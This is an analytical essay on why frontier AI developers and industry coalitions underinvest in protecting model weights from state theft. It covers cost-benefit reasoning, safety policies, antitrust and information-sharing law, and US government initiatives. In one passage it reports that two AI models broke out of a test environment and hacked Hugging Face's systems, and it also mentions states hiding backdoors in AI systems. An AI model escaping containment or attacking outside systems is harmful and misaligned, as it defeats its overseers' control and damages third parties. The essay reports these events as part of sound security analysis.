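Laboratories seem to worry most that stronger security will slow their research, and at least one is trying to measure the effect. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the company built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security practices and ran real computing jobs inside it to see how much productivity it would lose. In May 2026 Anthropic moved the project's deadline from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted the same people to harden its existing systems first. It also said that early discussions had left it sceptical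 that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By October Anthropic reported that it had broadly met the goal, had begun using some of the controls in production, and planned to run models for users in isolated environments soon. It had not worked on physical security to match, and it gave no figure for the lost productivity in its update.

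Anthropic says it is spending money on defences against the world's best-resourced attackers, although no rule requires it and there is no sign that its rivals are doing the same. This is the best evidence against a purely cynical version of the incentive explanation.

### When a developer stops spending

A developer that thinks only about its own finances will buy a security measure if

(fall in the yearly chance of theft) × (what a theft would cost the developer) > (yearly cost of the measure).

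Suppose, for illustration, that a measure costs $1 billion a year and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 10 percent to 4 percent. If a theft would cost the developer $10 billion, the measure saves it an average of $0.6 billion a year. That is less than the measure costs, so the developer doesn't buy it.

If the theft also causes $20 billion of harm to other people, for example through attacks the thief carries out with the stolen model, the total loss is $30 billion and the measure prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm a year. Society would gain from the purchase, but the company paying for it would lose $0.4 billion a year.

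Nevo's argument for government involvement centers on externalities, the economic term for harms that fall on outsiders. In one example, a foreign state hides a backdoor in an AI system for use in a future war. The backdoor doesn't hurt the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to find it. Gekker and colleagues add that each further layer of protection costs much more than the last, while the benefits increasingly go to society instead of the company.

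The strength of this argument depends on the costs and probabilities, and nobody knows the real figures. With the figures above, the developer would decide the measure was worth buying if a theft cost it more than about $16.7 billion, or if it thought theft was more likely. For example, if the measure cut the risk from 50 percent to 20 percent, it would save an expected $3 billion a year, three times its price, even with a private loss of $10 billion. Executives who estimate the risk from public incidents would probably put it low, since none of those incidents is a state theft of frontier weights.

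The private loss may also be smaller than it looks. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since a state like Russia lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI on price, and the developer could respond by releasing something better. Banerjee also thinks stolen weights are worth less if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind the frontier. Banerjee worries more about the theft of an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research, because a country that is behind could use it to catch up. Much of the damage from that theft would fall on people outside the company, which widens the gap between private and public losses.

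### Three laboratories and one thief

The calculation so far treats each developer separately, but a state that wants a frontier model may accept any developer's. Suppose three developers have equally useful models and each faces a 10 percent chance of theft a year, independently of the others. The chance that all three keep their weights for the year is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9 percent, so the chance that at least one has them stolen is 27.1 percent.

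| Laboratories that buy the measure | Chance of at least one theft, if the risks are independent | Chance of a theft, if the thief makes one attempt on the weakest laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 10% |
| One | 22.2% | 10% |
| Two | 17.1% | 10% |
| All three | 11.5% | 4% |

In the middle column, one laboratory acting alone gets a bit under a third of the reduction that all three could achieve together. In the last column it gets nothing, because the thief targets another laboratory instead. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, since they can switch targets but may also want a particular model or try several laboratories at once.

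Whether a consortium agreement to prevent weight theft would pay off for its members depends on whom a theft harms. If it harms only the robbed laboratory and the general public, each laboratory would spend $1 billion to save itself $0.6 billion, whatever the others did, so three companies that agreed to invest together would each still lose money.

An agreement makes sense if a theft from one laboratory hurts all of them. For example, a foreign company might use a stolen model to compete with all three, or an attack carried out with the model might lead to heavy regulation of the whole industry. Suppose any theft costs each laboratory $10 billion, no matter whose weights are stolen. A laboratory that buys the measure alone reduces the overall risk by 4.9 percentage points, which saves it about $0.5 billion, less than the $1 billion price. If all three buy it, the risk falls by 15.6 points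 and each saves about $1.6 billion, which is more than it pays.

The agreement would be fragile, though. Once two laboratories have paid, the third can save $1 billion by dropping out, while its expected losses rise by only about $0.6 billion. Each laboratory would be tempted to do this, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a laboratory has restricted its outgoing data or vetted its staff. The laboratories would need to inspect one another or have an outside body do it.

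### What developers have promised

If this reasoning describes how developers think, we would expect them to promise strong security on the condition that their rivals provide it too. Developers state their intentions in frontier safety policies, which base the protection a model should get on its dangerous abilities. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twenty companies had agreed to write such a policy and twelve had published one. The current policies of Anthropic and Google both contain conditions about rivals' security.

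| What the model can do | Level Google recommends for the field | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons | SL2 plus extra measures | Its existing protections, called ASL-3, or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to invent new weapons of this kind | No separate level | At least ASL-3, applied to more uses | Roughly SL4 |
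| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 | Research on stronger security, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly SL4 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | The same as for speeding up research | Roughly SL4 |

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL2 for models that greatly help with cyberattacks, with extra protections against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. Google accepts that such models "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but considers stronger security probably not worth the "costs to innovation", partly because defenders will also be able to automate their work. Google notes that its actual security may be higher than these minimums.

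Google recommends SL4 only once a model can do the work of any of its AI research teams at a similar cost, and says the whole field must take this on. It also describes its recommended levels as "of limited social utility" if others don't follow them. That would be right if thieves always targeted the weakest laboratory, but it is too pessimistic if each laboratory's risk of theft is independent of the others'.

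Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes the same argument and also changes Anthropic's commitments because of it. Earlier versions promised to reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Since February 2026 the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own because of a "collective action problem" in which the least careful developers would set the pace if careful ones paused while others carried on.

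Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their overall safety, and delay its own models until it does. If one competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, it will make a serious effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models. It will also delay them if it has a clear lead and can't show that its own model is safe enough.

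The current ASL-3 protections leave out most of the attackers at the top of RAND's scale. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company but covered broader state campaigns. In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders, where it had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people getting around a model's safeguards, more likely through a clever prompt than a theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That argument is reasonable for terrorists and amateurs, but it doesn't cover what a government might do with the model.

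Promises to match competitors can also hold security back. One reason Google may consider its security adequate is that it matches the security of other models with similar abilities. If two developers both relied on such a clause, they could both stay at SL3 indefinitely without breaking their own policies.

These conditions begin at SL4, well before outside experts expect private incentives to become insufficient. Gekker and colleagues think private investment can reach SL4, and Ladish thought it might for some companies. Either the experts are too optimistic or the developers are more cautious in their promises than in their spending. Anthropic's work on isolated environments is some evidence for the second possibility.

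### Why the broad coalitions still don't act

Frontier developers see weight theft as a shared problem, but they haven't taken it to a body like CoSAI, partly because most of the other members wouldn't gain much. A theft would harm a security vendor or a bank mainly as part of the general public, and companies don't usually join trade groups to protect themselves from that kind of loss.

A more important reason is that a CoSAI paper wouldn't supply what the laboratories are missing. Software companies that wanted to sign their models lacked an agreed format, which a group of engineers could write. Laboratories already have RAND's list of measures, which has been public since 2024. If the reasoning above is right, they are held back by the cost and the lack of any way to check that rivals are paying it too. CoSAI doesn't fund data centres or inspect its sponsors, and its guidance is voluntary.

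Work on applications can also reach more readers. A paper on agents might be useful to thousands of companies, while a paper on stopping state theft of frontier weights would have perhaps a dozen serious readers.

The $1 billion in the calculation is the cost of guards, chips and slower research. A few engineers could write a thirty-page paper in a few weeks, and the SL5 Task Force has produced a much longer document with people from some of the same companies. High costs can therefore explain why laboratories haven't reached SL5, but the small audience better explains why the coalitions have written so little about it.

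### Members that publish weights or sell chips

Some members have even less to gain from keeping weights secret. A developer that publishes its weights needs to protect them from tampering but doesn't need to keep them secret. A chip company doesn't lose a sale when a thief copies someone else's model, and it sells more chips if many organisations run their own models than if they all rent from three providers.

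NVIDIA led the launch of the Open Secure AI Alliance with nearly 40 companies (Muncaster, 2026, *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*). The alliance says that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition spreads beyond model developers to "chips, applications, and services", which keeps the benefits of AI widely shared. This is a reasonable argument about competition, but NVIDIA would also do very well under those conditions.

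The alliance argues that defenders need to inspect and adapt the models they rely on, and run them on machines they control. An attack days before the launch illustrated this argument. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face said it used an open-weight Chinese model to fight off the attack because the safety filters on American closed models made them less useful for the job.

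The main reply is that attackers get the same freedom as defenders. Gene Moody, a technology executive at the software company Action1, told Muncaster that once a model is running on someone's own hardware, its safety controls are software that they can remove or retrain. This is also the main reason to worry about stolen weights. Moody's argument is therefore a reason to worry that published models near the frontier give away much of what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The alliance's position implies that keeping weights secret improves safety less than supporters of secrecy claim.

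NVIDIA says defenders need frontier closed models as well as open ones, a more moderate position than its commercial interest might suggest. It also has some stake in secrecy, because it can sell chips that keep weights encrypted while in use. Microsoft, which belongs to the alliance, CoSAI and the Frontier Model Forum, has interests on both sides. Open-weight members give a coalition less reason to work on weight theft, but there's no evidence that they have blocked such work.

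### What experts ranked as important and as cost-effective

A consortium could also avoid weight security for a public-spirited reason, which is that other work does more good for the effort. The study by Gekker and colleagues, published in July 2026, allows a rough test of this. They began with interviews with five senior experts, out of 30 they had invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts then estimated how much effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing efforts on the same problem. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

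importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

Before averaging the importance ratings, they converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. The table shows the original rankings, before they merged some similar projects for the final report.

| Rank | Most important (score) | Most cost-effective (score) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other states (46.9) | Hub of AI security resources (2.29) |
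| 2 | Sharing government intelligence with laboratories (46.8) | Methods for auditing AI companies' security (1.74) |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents (46.0) | Specifications for elite red-teaming, meaning test attacks by experts (1.27) |
| 4 | Confidential computing for weights and code (42.7) | Guidance on responding to AI incidents (1.00) |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code (41.0) | Risk management for AI agents (0.84) |
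| 6 | Public-private investment in secure AI (38.5) | Studying how an AI could attack its own host systems (0.65) |
| 7 | Organisations for sharing information on incidents (37.9) | Rules for reporting incidents (0.59) |
| 8 | Methods for auditing AI companies' security (36.8) | Technical standards for securing AI models (0.54) |
| 9 | Tamper-proof hardware for storing and using weights (35.5) | Linking hacking abilities to effects on society (0.53) |
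| 10 | Provable limits on what an AI can do (35.2) | Shared vocabulary (0.51) |

Only auditing is on both lists. About half of the most important projects deal with state attackers or the secrecy of weights, but none of the most cost-effective ones is mainly about either. Confidential computing has a cost-effectiveness score of 0.02. Dividing its importance by that score gives a combined figure for effort and existing work of roughly 2,000, compared with about 4 for the resource hub. Gekker and colleagues say the number of existing efforts had the least influence of the three factors, so most of the difference probably comes from effort.

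On this evidence, volunteers who only wanted to do as much good as possible might well produce the same work as CoSAI, including its guidance on incidents and the risks of agents. That weakens the commercial explanation, since we would expect much the same papers from either motive.

The two predictions differ on permission rules for agents. With a cost-effectiveness score of 0.03, these rules rank about as low as tamper-proof hardware for weights, yet CoSAI has published repeatedly on what agents should be allowed to do. The commercial explanation would predict this, since agents have many buyers and weight hardware has few. But this is only one comparison, and the experts scored a research programme, not a guidance paper.

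The rankings are shaky. Because a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4, a project's importance score mostly reflects how many people gave it a 5. If all 14 participants rated a project, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its score by 6.4 points, and fewer than 12 points separate first place from tenth. The researchers also found participants through their professional networks and could count only existing efforts that were public or that people told them about.

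Several of the study's authors also had a financial interest in the results, which they disclosed. Three work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and security assessments to frontier laboratories, and two of those three, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo, co-founded the company and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the method, which ranked auditing and red-teaming second and third for cost-effectiveness. Another author co-founded a start-up that makes monitoring tools for AI agents. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosure and check whether the method favoured anyone. These interests are a reason for caution about the high scores for audits, red-teaming and agent risk, but they don't obviously explain why hardware for protecting weights scored so low.

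The project at the top of the cost-effectiveness list is a public collection of AI security documents and training materials, "including materials on defending from nation-states". By the experts' ratings, collecting and publishing the kind of guidance that the broad coalitions have mostly left out would be one of the best uses of a small amount of effort.

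## Secrecy and legal limits on sharing

States can read public guidance on how to defend against them, a drawback that guidance on model signing doesn't have. This may be why the coalitions publish so little about weight theft. Companies might be working on the problem together in private, or they might want to but worry about legal penalties for sharing information.

### Designs, gaps and intelligence

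A document's usefulness to a thief depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. For example, people could know three different things about a limit on outgoing data, which slows the copying of a large file of weights.

The general design is to put the limit in hardware and assume a thief can shrink the file tenfold. A spy who reads this learns that the theft could take months but gains no way to speed it up. Cryptographers have long worked on this basis. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

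A company's actual configuration, including its gaps, is much more useful to a spy. Suppose one laboratory's limit is 1 megabit per second, but a maintenance link in one building bypasses it until a new part arrives in March. A spy who learned this would know where to break in and how long the gap would last.

An intelligence agency may also know something about the attackers, for example that a foreign service has found a flaw in the equipment that enforces the limit. If the agency published this, the foreign service would learn it was being watched and might work out how. Governments therefore classify such information, and most employees of a consortium's members lack the clearance to see it.

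The first two kinds of knowledge are hard to keep apart, because good general advice often comes from particular failures. If engineers at one laboratory keep switching off the limit to debug crashed training runs, the other laboratories should know. A survey of 10,000 companies could report the habit without exposing any of them, but if a survey of six frontier developers reported it, an attacker would have only six companies to check.

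### What an open consortium can handle

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) can realistically work only with general designs, because its contributors discuss drafts in public and its *OP Charter* commits it to "publicly-available resources" that anyone can reuse. An engineer from a frontier developer would have to decide what to leave out before writing a draft, since checking the finished paper for dangerous content would be too late. That is a good reason to keep a laboratory's defences out of CoSAI, but CoSAI could still publish a paper on general designs for protecting model weights, as it does on other subjects.

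According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*, experts review all the workstream's material before release because publications on AI and cyber threats can create "significant security risks and information hazards", the latter meaning harm that comes from spreading true information. The policy covers research on what models can do for hackers, such as how to test a model's hacking ability, and the Forum doesn't mention guidance on protecting model weights there. The workstream still released a report on managing advanced cyber risks in February 2026.

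The people who have written most about weight theft describe a different difficulty, in that they lack information rather than withhold it. Thiergart and colleagues attribute the open questions in their draft to conflicting expert opinions and "limited access to relevant information". One of those questions is whether anyone can protect a long-distance link between two sites from a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. The people who know most about this probably work for agencies that try to break into such links.

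RAND used some of this private knowledge by listing certain attack methods based on what its experts said. Readers learn that a method works, but not who used it or against whom.

### Guidance that is already public

Much of the general design is public, so secrecy can't explain why the coalitions leave it out. RAND published its 38 attack routes and its lists of countermeasures in 2024, before CoSAI existed. A CoSAI workstream could have summarised them for developers without telling a thief anything new. The SL5 draft is also public, and the Anthropic and OpenAI security officials it acknowledges wished to be named. They would have been unlikely to want this if they thought publishing general requirements would help spies.

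Governments with far more to hide also publish general designs. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the construction rules for secure rooms that the SL5 draft borrows. A spy can learn from these rules what to expect, but not the floor plan of a particular building or which alarm is broken.

Thiergart and colleagues also published weaknesses, pointing out that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to leak data. Companies disclose some of their own gaps too, as Anthropic did with the physical security of its isolated environments.

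A better argument for secrecy is based on who gains from publication. CoSAI's guidance on connecting agents to tools describes some threats that an attacker could try immediately, but many companies need to know about them. Advice on guarding frontier weights has so few readers that it could be sent to them privately.

However, the most capable states are the attackers who matter most here, and they would learn the least from a list of standard defences because they are well ahead of public knowledge. Weaker attackers would learn more, but mostly about attack routes they lack the resources to use.

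Secrecy better explains the lack of shared experience, such as which products failed, how staff got around a control, or how much a measure slowed research. Such knowledge needs a private channel, and experts want more of these channels. In the final ranking by Gekker and colleagues, which merged some projects from the original list, trusted systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

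### Why rivals worry about antitrust law

Private channels between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. US law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and someone who wins a private antitrust suit can normally collect three times their losses.

Writing voluntary guidance carries fairly little legal risk. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI sponsor CoSAI's papers although they compete for the same customers. The risk grows when companies make promises to one another. If three laboratories agreed to buy an expensive security measure, all three would have higher costs and might pass them on to customers. If they also agreed to hold back new models until the measure was ready, customers would have to wait for those models.

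US courts have been unsympathetic to the kind of argument the laboratories could make, that the agreement protected the public. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

Joint pressure on suppliers carries a similar risk. If frontier developers all refused to buy chips without certain security features, they might get better-protected chips sooner, but a chip company could call the refusal a boycott.

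Antitrust law is therefore a plausible reason for the lack of binding promises between laboratories, which an agreement to invest together would need, but it doesn't explain the lack of papers well. Google and Anthropic each publish their own policy on what they will do if rivals do the same. A cautious lawyer would recommend this approach, though the companies may have chosen it for other reasons.

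Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that antitrust fears deter useful cooperation on AI security, and uses distillation as its case study. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed Chinese distillation campaigns against its own models in early 2026, and Just Security criticizes the lack of a coordinated response. By April, however, the three companies had begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

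The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* says the group's "legal and technical infrastructure" lets members exchange threat information confidentially while complying with antitrust law. So a small group of rivals can deal with the antitrust problem if they care enough to pay for the legal work. But companies outside the group don't benefit, and Just Security notes that neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up is a member.

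A 1993 federal law also lets research consortia limit their antitrust liability. If a consortium notifies the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission of its membership, antitrust plaintiffs can, in specified circumstances, recover only their actual damages. A group of defence companies filed such a notification in October 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993*. MLCommons, a consortium best known for its AI benchmarks, appears in a Federal Register notice of the same title (2025). The law doesn't make an unlawful agreement lawful, so it would be more useful to laboratories researching tamper-proof hardware together than to laboratories agreeing to delay their models.

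### Export control and public disclosure

According to the Frontier Model Forum, its director, Chris Meserole, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 that information sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export-control law allow companies to share. He wanted similar clarity about sensitive information that companies volunteer to government agencies, including when the public could obtain it. In a footnote he added that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

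Meserole didn't ask for a particular bill, since the Forum has a policy against lobbying. His testimony discussed distillation at some length but never mentioned stolen weights, so he didn't claim that the law had kept members from working on weight theft.

Export-control law is a problem for security engineers because it covers conversations as well as shipments. Under US rules, telling a foreign national about controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country, even if both people are in the United States. Many engineers at AI companies are not US citizens. Two laboratories that wanted to compare the security features of their chips might first have to find out whether the rules cover those features and check the nationality of every engineer involved.

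Export controls generally don't cover information that a company publishes for anyone to read. They therefore make private exchanges between rivals harder but give companies a reason to publish whatever they safely can. If export controls were the main obstacle to sharing, the coalitions would publish more general guidance on protecting weights.

The worry about disclosure comes from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Act exempts confidential business information, but a company has to hand over a document before the agency, and sometimes a court, decides whether it qualifies. A laboratory that gave an agency a list of its security gaps would be relying on that decision to keep the list confidential.

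### The 2015 information-sharing law

Congress addressed many of these worries in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Before it passed, companies' chief lawyers hesitated to share threat information because they feared lawsuits or attention from regulators, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains that the law covers sharing with the government and among private companies. It applies to cyber threat indicators, such as the traces an intruder leaves, and to defensive measures. Companies that follow its rules get limited liability, protection under antitrust law, and an exemption from freedom of information requests, according to Baker McKenzie and the legal blog Inside Privacy.

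The law would suit warnings about weight theft fairly well. A laboratory that found an intruder copying its weights could tell its rivals what to look for. The law is less suited to warnings about distillation, because its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, and it doesn't permit competitors to exchange customer lists or boycott anyone. A company that warns its rivals about a distiller may be naming a paying customer in the hope that they will all refuse to serve it.

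This may be why Meserole singled out distillation. It also counts against the legal explanation, because rivals have publicly begun to cooperate on distillation. If legal risk decided what companies worked on together, they would probably have started with weight theft.

The bigger problem now is that nobody can be sure how long the law will stay in force. Its original ten-year term has run out, and Congress has since passed only short renewals. The dates in the table come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Inside Privacy, and DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

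| Period | Status of the 2015 law |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force for its original term |
| 30 September to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| 30 January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force under a funding bill |
| 30 September to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding bill |

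On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew the information sharing law for ten years as part of the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). They argued that AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders must share information faster, and that defenders won't do so without legal certainty. Only the House version of the bill includes the ten-year renewal.

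The obstacle in the Senate is Rand Paul, chair of the homeland security committee, who insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He wants to restrict past practices at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that he considers a threat to free speech. Although the dispute is unrelated to AI, it means a laboratory's lawyers cannot say whether an arrangement they approve in November will have legal protection in late December.

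### Talking to the government

A separate arrangement, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, used to protect companies' conversations with the government. The council, set up in 2006, let the FBI, intelligence agencies and others meet the operators of services such as water, power and telecommunications. Federal law normally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep open records, but the council was exempt. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says this helped companies speak frankly without fear of disclosure requests or antitrust trouble (FDD, 2026).

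The Department of Homeland Security abolished the council in March 2025. According to FDD, oil and gas companies then refused to give the government a cybersecurity working group's findings and cancelled a spring meeting because they no longer knew what they could safely share. This is stronger evidence than any from the AI industry that legal uncertainty stops companies from cooperating on security. However, it concerns private talks with officials, and an open consortium does not need the council's legal protection to publish a paper.

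A replacement council, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI), arrived in mid-2026. The Department of Homeland Security exempted it from the open-meeting rules because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. ANCHOR-CI can include councils for industries that span several sectors, which might suit AI developers.

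However, Smart Cities Dive reports that the new body lacks the old one's liability protections and that the department has to renew it every two years. Errol Weiss, security chief of the organisation through which health companies share threat information, told the outlet that legal exposure often prevents companies from sharing details of sensitive incidents and that the government needs to address this exposure.

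These gaps may well be holding laboratories back now, particularly from disclosing their own weaknesses to officials. But they can't explain how the coalitions chose their subjects, because when CoSAI's founders settled on their first three workstreams in July 2024, the old council was still meeting and the 2015 law wasn't due to expire for more than a year.

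## What governments have taken on

Companies may publish little about state theft of weights because they regard preventing it as a job for governments. This would explain the coalitions' choices only if some government has accepted the job and the companies know which part they are still responsible for.

American defence contractors work under an arrangement like this. A firm that holds sensitive military information must implement a published list of NIST security controls and report any intrusion to the Pentagon within 72 hours. In return, the NSA offers it threat intelligence and some free security services. The firm knows what it must do and what help it can ask for, and it can lose its contracts if it fails to meet its obligations.

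Governments could help protect model weights by sharing intelligence, paying for protection, setting a standard or requiring developers to secure them. The US has gone furthest, but it has offered very little money.

### Pledges and reports, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including all five frontier developers that later co-founded CoSAI, promised the White House that they would invest in protecting unreleased model weights. In October President Biden ordered the developers of very large models to tell the government how they protected those weights. The requirement set no minimum standard for that protection, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

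When CoSAI's founders chose their first workstreams in July 2024, the government expected developers to guard their own weights, and five of the founders had promised to do so a year earlier.

Biden moved some of the work to federal agencies in October 2024 with his *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The administration said it had made tracking foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority and had directed agencies to give developers timely warnings. Trump replaced the memorandum in June 2026 with one that requires intelligence agencies to study foreign AI technologies that threaten the US but makes sharing threat intelligence with developers optional.

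### The NSA's centre and its guidance

The NSA announced an AI Security Center in September 2023 (Fortune, *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia*, 2023). The decision followed an NSA study that identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge, according to a report quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *NSA AI Security Center*. The agency's director said the centre would draw on foreign intelligence and contribute to best-practice guidelines.

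NSA's AI security centre is the best evidence that the coalitions could have expected a government to take on weight theft, because it was ten months old when CoSAI launched. But its official purpose is narrower than the study that led to it. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA's page for the centre under its new name, describes the job as promoting secure AI within national security systems and the defence industry. A frontier developer's training cluster falls outside both unless the developer does defence work.

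The centre covered weights in its first major guidance, published with allied agencies in April 2024. It advised organisations to harden the interfaces that give access to the weights, add hardware protections where feasible, and keep the files in an isolated vault. But this advice was for organisations that run models built by someone else. A developer still training its model has to protect many more copies, which its researchers need to work with every day.

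The NSA's later guidance covers many of the same subjects as CoSAI's. In May 2025 the NSA (2025) released joint advice on securing AI training data. In March 2026 it issued guidance on the AI supply chain, according to the digital policy project CADE's *NSA issues guidance on AI supply chain risks and cybersecurity vulnerabilities* (2026). In April the NSA (2026) joined Australia's cyber security agency and others in publishing advice on AI agents. This overlap suggests that the government has not taken on weight theft and left supply chains and agents to industry.

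Some of the NSA's help is private. In September 2024 Kristina Walter, who runs the NSA centre that works with industry, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a small number of partnerships with key AI companies. The centre had already enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity firms. The AI partnerships could include briefings on attempts to steal weights, but outsiders couldn't know. Such briefings might explain why a frontier developer saw no need for a CoSAI paper, but not the choices of sponsors who never received them.

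### A playbook without a deadline

In June 2025 members of the House of Representatives introduced the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, which would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft. The bill did not pass on its own, but Congress included a version of it in the annual defence law, which took effect on 18 December 2025 (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025).

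| | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Progress report in 90 days, final report in 270 | None |
| Report to Congress | Required | Not required |
| Published form | A version for the private sector and a public version, with an optional classified annex | Classified or unclassified, as the NSA's director decides |
| Work with companies | Not compared here | Optional for both sides |

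The NSA can therefore meet its obligation without publishing anything. If Congress had kept the bill's timetable, the progress report would have been due on 18 March 2026 and the final one on 14 September. No public version of the guidance appears to exist. The NSA's notices about frontier models that summer and autumn concerned distillation and the general danger of AI-assisted hacking.

Under the House bill, the NSA would also have identified any levels of security that would need substantial government involvement, and analysed how that involvement would work. Companies would then have known where their own responsibility ended. Congress dropped this provision from the final law.

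Even so, Section 6601 comes closer to addressing state theft of model weights than anything the broad coalitions have published. Congress named the threat as "technology theft by nation-state adversaries" and made the NSA responsible for guidance on it. The agency must identify the weaknesses specific to protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage, and the parts of AI development that would most help a rival state if it obtained them.

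### The White House's plans

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that agencies work with leading developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It also called for technical standards for data centres that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, but only for military and intelligence use. Congress took up other parts of the plan in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) matches one of them to Section 1533, which covers how the Pentagon assesses the models it uses.

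*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026, makes it US policy to protect intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries", but does not mention model weights. Its main provision for frontier developers is a voluntary framework that lets them give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider-risk requirements on that access. These would protect the model while the government is using it, but not the copies in the developer's own data centres.

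It is unknown whether the finished framework goes further. The White House completed it in August but would not disclose its contents (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026), and it was still secret in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

Three days after the executive order, Trump signed a memorandum that comes nearer to accepting the task, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It orders the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships may include:

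- sharing threat intelligence;
- joint test attacks on AI systems;
- help with vetting staff;
- security research that companies can't undertake alone;
- better physical and cyber security for data centres;
- technical support like that given to defence contractors.

This list matches the needs of a developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 quite well, but everything on it is optional and depends on money that Congress has yet to provide. The only attack named in this passage of the memorandum is distillation, although GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) describes the wider aim as protecting frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries. The agencies had until 3 October to develop the partnerships, but neither they nor the companies appear to have announced one.

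The memorandum also ordered a plan, due in early September, for the computing that national security agencies need, including high-security AI facilities. The government wants these facilities for its own work, though developers could learn from them or perhaps one day rent space in them.

In October Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The force began a 120-day review and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). These incidents are models behaving in ways their developers did not intend, not thefts by spies. The review should end in February 2027.

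### Standards, contracts and state law

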